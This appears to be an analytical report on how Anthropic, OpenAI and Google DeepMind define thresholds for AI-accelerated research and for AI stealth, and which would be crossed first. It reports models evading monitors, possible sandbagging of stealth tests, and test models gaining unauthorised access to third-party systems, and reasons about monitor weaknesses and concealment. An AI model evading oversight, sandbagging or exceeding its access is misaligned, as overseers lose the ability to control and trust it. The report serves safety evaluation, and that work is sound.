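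Computing power is another constraint. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't explain all of the increase. In the week after OpenAI's restrictions on Astra took effect that month, the compute allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. This suggests that compute was still scarce and that researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting. If so, agents that propose more experiments would mostly lengthen the queue, unless they also picked better ones.

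AI progress can also speed up while test scores stay flat. Once a model solves every problem in a test, a more capable successor gets the same score, even if it contributes much more to research. A developer that relied on old benchmarks could then miss an acceleration until it appeared in the company's output. New tests reduce that risk, but researchers need time to build them, and the faster AI progresses, the sooner models solve every problem in them.

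## Putting both thresholds on one scale

Faster coding doesn't translate directly into faster AI progress, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for the pace of progress itself. These thresholds are the easiest to compare because all three concern speed.

### One company under three speed rules

Suppose a developer's AI progress runs at three times its baseline for several months, and automation is the plausible cause.

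| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: twice the baseline | Met | Three is more than two, provided further acceleration also seems likely |
| OpenAI: five times the 2024 pace (lagging indicator) | Not met | A generation of models would take almost seven weeks instead of four |
| Google DeepMind: "substantially" faster than historical rates | Undecided | The rule has no number |

The gap between a doubling and a fivefold speed-up is larger than it looks because scale-up compounds. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a 9x effective scale-up, so a year at double that pace would bring 81x, at triple the pace 729x, and at five times the pace about 59,000x. If a company's pace doubled every year, it would take about 16 months to go from Anthropic's threshold to OpenAI's. OpenAI would then wait several more months to see whether the pace lasted.

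The table uses one baseline for all three companies, but they don't all measure from the same one. Suppose progress without AI would always be 10 units a year, and help from AI had already raised actual progress to 15 in 2024. A company now at 30 units a year has tripled its pace by Anthropic's baseline but only doubled it by OpenAI's. It would meet OpenAI's indicator at 75 units a year, rather than the 50 it would need if OpenAI used Anthropic's baseline.

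METR's study of Anthropic provides a real case for testing the rules. METR compared the pace in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That whole range is well below OpenAI's factor of five. Anthropic's factor of two falls inside the range, so its rule gives no clear result, and Google DeepMind's rule gives no clear result at any speed.

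The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look bigger than it was.

The ratio changes again if the baseline is progress without AI. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If AI supplied 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without that extra help would be about 1.2, and the actual pace would be 1.6 times as fast. But Anthropic's researchers already used AI before October 2025, so the pace without any AI may be lower than 1.2 and the true ratio higher.

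The date at which an analyst splits the data can matter even more. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* describes the jump in Anthropic's capability index when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. With the split at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, which is close to OpenAI's limit. The post estimates the jump from a graph at about 8 points. A gain of that size previously took about six months, so making it in two is a speedup by a factor of 3. Neither figure shows a lasting change, because both rest on a single unusually large step.

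A new training method can also double the pace without any automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of four measures. The data fit best when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had their own trend, two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. A company that used the older models as its baseline could have doubled its pace by switching to reasoning models, even if people had done all the research. Anthropic's rule guards against attributing such a speedup to automation by requiring that automation be a plausible cause.

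The result also depends on whose progress a rule covers. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi describes how the technologist Ramez Naam compared Anthropic's models with other companies' models on the same index. Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend, but Naam found no acceleration across the field, because Anthropic had been catching up with OpenAI. thezvi thinks the right test is to compare Claude models with earlier Claude models. He is probably correct for Anthropic's rule, but Google DeepMind's "AI progress" could refer to either the company or the field, so the two comparisons could lead to opposite conclusions.

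### Task length as a common unit

Comparing a research threshold with a deception threshold requires a unit that applies to both abilities. Time is a natural candidate because doing research and hiding sabotage both take a person time.

METR's 50% time horizon already rates models by how long the tasks they can do take people. Training a simple classifier takes a skilled person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours.

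Leading models reached the top of this scale in 2026. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so METR gives no precise estimates above that point, though it was working on longer tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's capability index to infer a horizon of about 40 hours, which exceeds the 30 hours of the longest task in METR's suite.

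A few research thresholds convert easily into hours. The two-month limit that the LessWrong post proposed for OpenAI is about 320 working hours, twenty times METR's ceiling. Microsoft's High level of autonomy starts at several days of human work, which is near the ceiling. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules about the speed of progress have no equivalent in hours, because a model could succeed at half of its month-long projects while computing power still limited progress.

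For deception, one could define a covert horizon as the length of the secret tasks that a model completes half the time without a monitor noticing. UK AISI estimated something fairly close, a half-hour horizon for the maths problems that GPT-6 Astra solves without written reasoning. A monitor can't see this thinking, but UK AISI did not have a monitor try to catch the model, and the tasks were maths problems rather than sabotage.

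METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment that could supply the missing part. METR had one model review an agent's actions and flag whether the agent was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. Testers could vary the length of the second task to find the length at which the agent finishes it unnoticed in half of its attempts.

Monitoring could limit such a horizon even for an agent that can do any task. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of catching the agent in each hour of secret work. The agent then has an even chance of escaping notice for about 13.5 hours, since 0.95^13.5 is about 0.5. If a better monitor has a 20% chance of catching it each hour, the same agent's covert horizon drops to about three hours.

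Stealth also needs a higher success rate than AI research does. A researcher can throw away a failed experiment and try again, so an agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful. A saboteur that fails half the time gets caught quickly and may lose its access for good. Time horizons shrink rapidly as the required success rate rises. Todd estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at about 40 hours for a 50% success rate and about 6 hours for 80%.

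Even if a model had the same time horizon for secret work and for AI research, the two abilities wouldn't necessarily be equally dangerous. Four hours of secret work might be enough to disable a company's activity logs, while four hours of research seldom changes the pace of AI progress. Someone would still have to decide how long a horizon is dangerous for each ability, which is the judgement the common unit was supposed to replace.

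### Equivalence to human experts

Developers could instead compare a model with people who have the same skill. OpenAI already does this for research, using a mid-career engineer as the comparison, and for deception, using planted flaws that survive expert review. Google DeepMind's safety argument likewise refers to the stealth of the most skilled humans.

Nobody has a good sample of human saboteurs to compare a model with. A company can watch its engineers work, look up their salaries and give a model the same tasks, but it knows about saboteurs mostly from those it has caught, who are probably less skilled than those it hasn't. Testers can pay security experts to act as saboteurs, but those experts lack a real insider's fear of prison and months of inside knowledge.

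Human equivalence is hard to measure even for research, where companies have many people to compare with. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR found that the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample, the wording and detail of the questions, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. According to Infobae, METR later that year also treated Anthropic employees' estimate of a twelvefold productivity gain as very weak evidence, partly because the employees had put little effort into their answers to informal polls.

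METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. This is a problem for the whole scale, because a model could have worse judgement than every human researcher and still greatly speed up their work by being available at any hour in thousands of copies. Running many copies can also help a model deceive, since each copy can try a different way around a monitor, but one careless copy can expose all of them.

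### A general capability index

Epoch's and Anthropic's indexes both combine benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker at the same time, so a model that solves only easy problems gets a lower score than one that solves the same number of hard ones. Anthropic includes benchmarks that are not public, so its scores differ from those that outsiders can calculate.

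If research ability and stealth both rise with general ability, a developer could express both thresholds as index scores and see which is lower.

OpenAI's different ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which have similar scores on Anthropic's index, suggest that the index doesn't track research ability closely enough to determine whether a model has crossed even the AI research threshold. The index is even less closely tied to deception, since successful concealment is hard to verify and METR describes the index's tasks as easy to verify.

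Testers could look for the connection by measuring many models. In a hypothetical example, models that score 160 on the index evade a certain monitor in 20% of attempts, and models that score 170 evade it in 60%. By linear interpolation, evasion would reach 50% at a score of 167.5. Anyone could then compare that score with the one at which models start to double the pace of research.

But the line may shift with the next change in training. OpenAI attributed most of GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability to shorter and less informative reasoning, and a company can shorten a model's reasoning without making the model more intelligent. A model with the same index score and longer reasoning might be much easier to monitor. Developers would have to redo the conversion for each new type of model, so it would be least reliable for the models they most need to assess.

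### When the burden of proof decides the order

Suppose, for illustration, that someone solves all these problems and puts stealth and research ability on the same scale. A model starts at zero on both and gains one point a month on each. Both thresholds are 10, and tests of either ability can be wrong by up to 2 points in either direction.

The developer declares the stealth threshold crossed when it cannot rule out a crossing, which happens at an estimate of 8 because the true value could then be 10. It declares the research threshold crossed only when tests have shown a crossing, which happens at an estimate of 12 because the true value must then be at least 10. If the estimates are accurate on average, the declarations come in months 8 and 12, although the model reached both thresholds on the same day.

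The effect can also reverse the order in which the thresholds appear to be reached. If research ability has a head start of 3 points, the model actually reaches the research threshold in month 7, three months before the stealth threshold, but the developer still declares the stealth threshold reached first.

| Invented case | Stealth reached | Stealth declared | Research reached | Research declared |
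|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal abilities | Month 10 | Month 8 | Month 10 | Month 12 |
| Research 3 points ahead | Month 10 | Month 8 | Month 7 | Month 9 |

The gap due to the burden of proof equals the sum of the two margins of error divided by the monthly progress. Better tests or faster progress would shrink it. If both abilities rose by two points a month, the four-month gap would shrink to two months.

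If a model sandbags by hiding 3 points of its stealth, testers don't see an estimate of 8 until month 11, a month after the model has crossed the threshold. If they suspect this and widen their margin of error from 2 points to 5, they declare the crossing at an estimate of 5, which again comes in month 8. The wider margin restores the early warning, but only if testers have some idea of how much the model could be hiding.

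METR's figures for Anthropic show the same effect with real data. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a developer could neither rule out a doubling nor show one. If the interval kept the same proportions at other speeds, a developer could no longer rule out a doubling once the estimate reached about 1.4, but could show one only from about 2.5. Between those estimates, whether the threshold counts as crossed would depend on which rule applies.

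Anthropic and its critics had this dispute in November over Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi rejected Anthropic's verdict that the model had not met the threshold, arguing that Anthropic could not say so with confidence given METR's report. METR's estimate was for a later internal model, which makes it slightly less relevant, but thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability. Anthropic might have had to agree with him under the burden of proof it dropped in February.

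### Monitors improve and staff change

A developer that sets a fixed number on any of these scales also assumes that whatever it compares the model with will stay the same. For stealth, the comparison is with the oversight in place. In METR's monitoring experiment, detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the models behind the agent and the monitor.

This could make the timing of a deception threshold very hard to predict. If an agent and its monitor both improve by one point a month, the gap between them stays the same, and the agent may never become able to evade the monitor. If the agent only had to evade a fixed set of basic activity logs, it would get steadily better at this and eventually succeed. Google DeepMind's reference to "basic oversight mechanisms" suggests a fixed standard, while OpenAI's tiers refer to monitoring in general, which is closer to a standard that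 rises as monitors improve.

The research-replacement threshold compares a model with a particular company's staff. Suppose a model can do a year of one researcher's work for $1 million. Anthropic's threshold allows the model to cost up to five times what the company pays a researcher. At a company that pays researchers $400,000 a year, the limit is $2 million, so the model is cheap enough. At a company that pays $150,000, the limit is $750,000, so the model is too expensive.

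Staffing changes can also move a company across the threshold, even if its models' capabilities stay the same. A company whose models could replace everyone on its staff would fall back below the threshold if it recruited ten exceptional scientists whom no model can match, and a company that lost its best researchers to a rival could cross it immediately.

The two comparisons are harder to separate once AI does research, because AI may then help build the monitors. A laboratory whose AI systems are excellent researchers might also have excellent monitors, so an advance that crosses the research threshold could move the deception threshold further away. It could also bring the deception threshold closer, if the agents that build the monitors leave gaps in them.

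### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that perplexity, the company's preferred measure of general progress, could also be used to set limits for the whole industry. In a second post eight days later, on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

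To calculate perplexity, testers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, reverse its sign and average the results. That average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each of them 1/4.

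OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The values below come from Pachocki's post, and the perplexities are calculated from them.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
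| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", of unknown kinds |

Pachocki argues that new abilities tend to emerge as perplexity falls, so a low value is a reason for caution even before anyone knows what to test for. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

He expects models further along this scale to be better at research and harder to oversee. AI could conceivably produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, like the one he saw in mathematics. He also expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to recognise tests more often and to be harder to audit. If he is right, one number would give some warning of both kinds of threshold. So far this is a forecast based on one company's models, and he offers no formula for converting a perplexity score into a level of stealth.

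The proposal does not need such a formula because it uses two measurements for different purposes. Perplexity, alongside other tests, would determine when developers have to stop. To continue, they would have to reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Altman and Brockman likewise want the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on how well developers can monitor their models.

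This arrangement makes sense because a developer only has to show that its oversight works before it builds a more capable model. It doesn't need to know how many points of stealth equal a doubling of research speed. Perplexity may also be harder to sandbag than a test of stealth, because developers can measure it on a base model, before they train it to act as an agent. But showing that the oversight works would still require the monitoring tests that a deceptive model could try to manipulate.

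Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, the first being that laboratories are hard to compare. Companies train on different mixtures of data, test on different texts and use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 100-byte passage equally well, so that the reversed logarithms add up to 20 for each. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. The second model then looks much worse, although it predicts the passage just as well.

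Microsoft was able to make a direct comparison because it already used the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to use the same test set. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the base model of MAI-2. Suleyman suggested that the industry might need to switch to bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the original text rather than the number of tokens. In the example above, both models would score about 0.29 bits per byte.

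Using bits per byte would solve the tokenizer problem, but results would still depend on the choice of text. A company whose programmers write code in OpenAI's style would have an advantage on OpenAI's test set. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from private code, as Infocom notes, citing TechCrunch. An independent body could help with both problems by keeping a secret test set.

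Perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training, which is a more serious problem for a safety limit. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In those years, OpenAI made most of its progress through later training and reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal, though GPT-5.2 was far better at the work that matters for both kinds of threshold. The additional evaluations that Altman and Brockman propose are therefore essential, and they would have to cover research and evasion separately.

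Perplexity is also a poor way to measure whether progress has doubled. It has a floor, because no model can predict every token in a text, and nobody knows where that floor is. If log-perplexity can't go below 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error, and a further fall of 0.05 removes half of what remains. The graph would seem to show progress slowing down even as gains of the same size removed a larger share of the remaining avoidable error.

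OpenAI's graph shows progress speeding up steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. Such an acceleration might meet the speed requirement in Anthropic's rule but not the requirement about its cause. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but considers possible.

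Others were more positive about using perplexity to set limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and set limits on, and urged other companies to publish their scores. thezvi wants Anthropic to publish its scores even if they can't yet be compared with OpenAI's, because changes between one company's successive models are already informative. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, however, Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

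Anthropic's policy could accommodate a shared measure. In a note on its research threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A perplexity limit could be one of these, since Anthropic could check it during training instead of waiting for signs of faster progress.

Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, so OpenAI's proposal is not yet a threshold. A complete rule might forbid developers to train below a log-perplexity of 0.70 until an independent body finds that their monitors catch 95% of sabotage attempts in agreed tests. Both numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure for either. It also hasn't explained how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

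## Which threshold would be crossed first under each framework

No published scale covers both stealth and AI research, so the order in which each company would cross the two thresholds has to be inferred from its definitions, test results and announcements, which don't always agree. The table gives the most likely order at each company as of 30 November 2026.

| Developer | Which ability comes first? | Which do tests show first? | Which does the company declare first? |
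|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Stealth, probably. A model only has to beat basic oversight | Stealth, probably. Gemini 4 Argon can often beat a monitor that reads its reasoning, and the company reports no significant acceleration | Stealth, probably. Doubt counts as a crossing for stealth but not for research |
| Anthropic | Sabotage before replacing the research staff. Unclear for doubling the pace | Undecided. Anthropic hasn't defined "moderate" subterfuge, and METR's estimate of the pace is too uncertain | Research, by formal determination on 10 November. In practice, Anthropic began treating sabotage as a live risk earlier |
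| OpenAI | Research at High, then reliable evasion, then research at Critical. The last step is a guess | Research. GPT-6.2 Astra met High, while the evasion tests have no pass mark | Research. The Preparedness Framework has no deception level to declare |

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's stealth level would probably be crossed before its research levels because it requires less. A model only has to get around "basic oversight mechanisms" to reach it, whereas the research levels require either a substantial acceleration that has already happened or the ability to replace a whole team. Google DeepMind also places stealth below the research levels, but it ranks them by harm, so the ranking alone doesn't predict the order in which they would be crossed.

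The evidence that Argon has more than basic stealth fits this order. The order is only probable because Google DeepMind has not published a pass mark for either ability.

The declarations could still come in the opposite order. Google DeepMind may use information about its own progress to judge the research levels, and its managers could notice a sudden acceleration at any time. But they learn about stealth mostly through testing, which may not happen until shortly before a release.

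### Anthropic

Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires only moderate subterfuge. To meet the replacement version of its research threshold, Anthropic's models would have to do the work of every research scientist and engineer in the company. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was still "far from" this, so its models will very likely cross the sabotage threshold before the replacement one.

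It is harder to say whether the sabotage threshold would be crossed before AI doubles the pace of progress. If automation has caused a doubling, Anthropic must already rely heavily on AI, and it has probably given its models some autonomy and access to code and experiments. The sabotage threshold requires these conditions too. The main open question would then be whether the models can hide their actions well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. The sabotage threshold would be crossed second only if models were still poor at hiding their actions when they doubled the pace, or if Anthropic, before handing much of the work to AI, declared that it expected a doubling.

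Tests haven't settled this. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but that doesn't rule out moderate ones. Anthropic also lists, as a limitation, that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. These incidents are good evidence of sustained autonomy but poor evidence of subterfuge, because Anthropic's investigation found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight. Anthropic did raise its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after such incidents and cited no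 new result on stealth.

The November declaration about AI research, which Zinner reported, came before any test had shown that the threshold had been crossed. The sabotage threshold can take effect without such a declaration because Anthropic makes its case about sabotage in every Risk Report. It published its pilot report on sabotage in 2025, before the threshold existed.

### OpenAI

The OpenAI Preparedness Framework sets levels for self-improvement but none for deception, so it gives no order between the two. Ordering them requires comparing the evasion half of Tier 2 in the company's Frontier Governance Framework with the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels for self-improvement.

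GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November. Its predecessor could often get past a monitor that saw only its reasoning, but almost never past a specialised monitor that saw everything. Tier 2 in the OpenAI governance framework requires reliable evasion across a variety of methods. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore seems to have reached High before Tier 2 evasion, unless it is much better than its predecessor at evading monitors.

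The Critical threshold is further away. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". No test has shown a model to be close to both reliable evasion and the Critical threshold, so it is still debatable whether reliable evasion will come first.

These orders could change if the frameworks are revised. If OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework adopted the monitoring-based limit that Anews reported, the company would have something close to a deception threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is also considering updating its policy to preserve human control over frontier model development.

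### Why a model that can do all the research would probably be stealthy

A model that could do every research job at an AI company could do the work of the people who design the monitors, write the tests for deception and decide which transcripts a person should read. It could therefore work out what the monitors are designed to detect and what they miss.

The argument has three steps:

1. A model that can do all of a laboratory's research can do its research on oversight.
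2. A model that can do research on oversight can find weaknesses in it.
3. A model that can find those weaknesses and carry out long projects can exploit at least one of them without being noticed.

If every step holds, any model that can automate all the research is also stealthy. The first stealthy model is therefore either the first complete researcher or an earlier model. The third step is the least certain. If it had an 80% chance of holding for the first complete researcher, and the other steps were certain, there would be a 20% chance that full automation came before stealth.

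The argument fits Anthropic's replacement test best, because the staff to be replaced appear to include safety researchers. It also fits OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent". It is a little weaker for Google DeepMind's automation level, which covers only teams that improve AI capabilities. Those teams may know little about monitoring, but they work with the training and testing software that monitors depend on.

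None of the three companies makes the argument in this strong form. Anthropic warns that systems at its research threshold "might" have strong capabilities for deception, and Google DeepMind has written that research ability may indicate a greater ability to undermine human control. Both statements describe abilities that tend to occur together, which doesn't establish that one requires the other.

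Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a different reason to worry about the order. He expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but thinks progress there is "unlikely to be fast enough" to allow pretraining to accelerate as much as it could. He doesn't say which threshold models would cross first. But a model's ability to evade oversight depends on how good the oversight is, so if oversight improves more slowly than models do, a model needs less skill at hiding than it would if oversight kept pace.

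According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic similarly warned in its October filing that increasingly capable models had become better at circumventing oversight, including by concealing misaligned objectives or behaviour. This would be expected if deception and AI research abilities rise together, but it doesn't show which will reach its threshold first.

If the argument is right, no model that can replace a whole research staff will be bad at stealth. A model could appear to be a counterexample by failing stealth tests on purpose. To check for this, testers could train the model directly on stealth tasks. A sudden jump in its score after a little training would suggest that it already had the skill, while slow improvement would be some evidence that it had lacked it.

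### Objection from uneven skills

Developers train models heavily on research tasks, where a faster program or a fixed bug provides a clear reward. They don't deliberately reward models for hiding sabotage, and they try to train deception out when they find it. A model might therefore become very good at research while remaining bad at sabotage, even if it can explain exactly how the safeguards against sabotage work.

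This objection to the third step is a good one for models that can do most research jobs, but it is less convincing for a model that can do all of them. Some safety researchers test monitors by trying to get past them, and a model that could replace those researchers would have to be able to do the same. The objection then rests on the difference between a test and real sabotage, since a researcher can attack a monitor a hundred times and report the best attempt, while a saboteur may lose its access after one mistake.

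Training can also teach concealment by accident. If a developer penalises every shortcut its monitor detects, a model that takes shortcuts the monitor misses earns at least as much reward as one that does the work honestly. Skills useful for hiding can also improve abruptly. For example, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought almost four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

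### Objection from visible reasoning

Models still need to write out their reasoning to solve many hard problems. If a monitor reads that reasoning, a model could do excellent research but be unable to plan a complicated deception without revealing the plan. This gap between its research and deception abilities would not depend on how much it knows about its monitors.

This objection to the argument has more experimental support than the others. Argon becomes worse at hard tasks when it evades monitoring of its reasoning, and neither Astra nor Sol could secretly solve maths problems that needed long written work.

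Its weakness is that sabotage may need much less reasoning than research does. A model might spend forty hours working openly on a training system, then need only a few minutes of thought to see where a small change would do lasting damage. UK AISI's tests suggest that Astra can do far more than Sol without written reasoning, so models' ability to plan without writing anything down seems to be growing.

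Pachocki doesn't appear to expect monitoring visible reasoning to be enough for long, since he gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a milestone for continuing development. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour.

The objection also matters less for Google DeepMind than for OpenAI, because a model that such a monitor always catches might still reach Google DeepMind's stealth level, while legible reasoning could keep it below OpenAI's Tier 2 for much longer.

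### Speed without replacement

Whether AI can replace a complete researcher does not settle whether it has crossed a threshold for research speed, because AI can accelerate research while people still do the hardest parts. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR nevertheless estimated that the pace of progress at the company had almost doubled.

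Pachocki describes how a narrow ability could cause a much larger acceleration. He thinks discussions of automation pay too little attention to research on pretraining algorithms, where AI could cause a step change. Deep learning researchers have missed simple insights for years, and a model good at finding them might produce many in quick succession. People could still choose the projects, run the experiments and manage the computers.

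Under Anthropic's definitions, a model could cross the AI research threshold before the sabotage threshold. Suppose a model only proposes algorithms in a chat window, and engineers test every proposal by hand. If three of its ideas double the pace of progress, the model might meet the research threshold without the extensive access that the sabotage threshold requires. It would also have had little opportunity to learn how the company monitors its agents.

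So far this is only a possibility, though Pachocki reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's newest models. At Anthropic, AI has sped up research mainly by doing work inside the company's systems, which gives models the access and experience that a saboteur would need. The partial automation that companies have adopted therefore makes the research-first order less likely than it would be if AI only supplied ideas.

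Fear of deception can also delay the crossing of a research threshold. UA.News reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely for fully autonomous design of new frontier models, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. If a company restricts its models for this reason, progress may stay below double the old pace even though the models could do more. This caution especially affects Google DeepMind's acceleration level, which counts only acceleration that has happened. The stealth threshold would then appear to be crossed first partly because concern about deception had slowed the research.

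Partially automated AI safety research can also be useful well before a model reaches either kind of research threshold, because a model can find a bug in a monitor or write hundreds of test cases without replacing a researcher.

### What an assessor should do when the order is unclear

An assessor should date the verdict and list the models and monitors it covers. Anthropic found no sustained AI-driven doubling when it released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but seven weeks later it determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected. A September verdict would have been out of date by mid-November, even if it had been right about Opus 5.5.

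Tests of AI research ability and stealth should use the same version of a model, with the same tools and similar elicitation effort. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's "Model 3" that was stronger at AI research than Mythos 5.2, the version Anthropic released. Combining the early version's research score with the released version's stealth score could give the wrong order for crossing the thresholds, even if both scores were accurate.

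A provisional verdict is more useful if it comes with the evidence that would overturn it:

| Present verdict | Evidence that would reverse it |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: stealth before acceleration | The company reports a substantial acceleration while its best models, after thorough elicitation, still can't get past basic logs |
| Anthropic: sabotage before replacement | Models can do every research job, but monitors and reviewers still catch nearly all their attempts at sabotage |
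| OpenAI: High before reliable evasion | New tests show that a model from before GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably evade monitors that saw everything |
| OpenAI: reliable evasion before Critical | OpenAI produces a new generation of models every four weeks for several months, and its monitors still reliably catch sabotage |

Anthropic's doubling route lacks more basic evidence. Anthropic would have to define moderate subterfuge by a test result, such as the share of planted flaws that reach a training run unnoticed. Until it does, a better estimate of the pace of progress can show when the research threshold was met, but not whether sabotage came earlier.

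Assessors also shouldn't treat a failed stealth test as proof that a model lacks the ability. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model fails to evade a monitor in July but succeeds in October, it may already have had the ability in July. The assessor can say that tests showed the ability by October, but shouldn't say that the model gained it in October.

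Evidence that the model produces itself needs even more caution. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of sabotage risk. Such a review is worth requesting because Claude may find a mistake that people missed, and they can check whether the mistake is real. But a favourable review is weak evidence that the model has not crossed the deception threshold. Suppose a dangerous model would write a favourable review 95% of the time to avoid suspicion, while a harmless one would do so 80% of the time because it sometimes raises honest concerns. A favourable review would then slightly raise the probability that the model is dangerous.

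The same problem affects less obvious contributions, such as a model writing the stealth test, grading the answers or summarising the transcripts. IBTimes UK reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved. Using a different model as the grader doesn't fully solve this, since the two models may share a flaw.

To check a verdict that the deception threshold has not been crossed, assessors can set aside all evidence that the model under test, or one about as capable, helped to produce, and ask whether the rest still supports the verdict. If it doesn't, people should repeat the most important AI-assisted work themselves, for example by reading a random sample of the transcripts and having outside experts plant flaws that the AI reviewers don't know about. A weaker model with a long record of failing at stealth can do some of the remaining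 work, although it will miss more.

While the order remains uncertain, a company should design its safeguards as if the model crossed the deception threshold first. If that assumption is wrong, the company pays for monitoring it didn't strictly need, and some research takes longer. If it wrongly assumes that the model crossed the research threshold first, it may let a deceptive model help build the monitors and training data for its successors, and may not discover the damage until those successors are in use.
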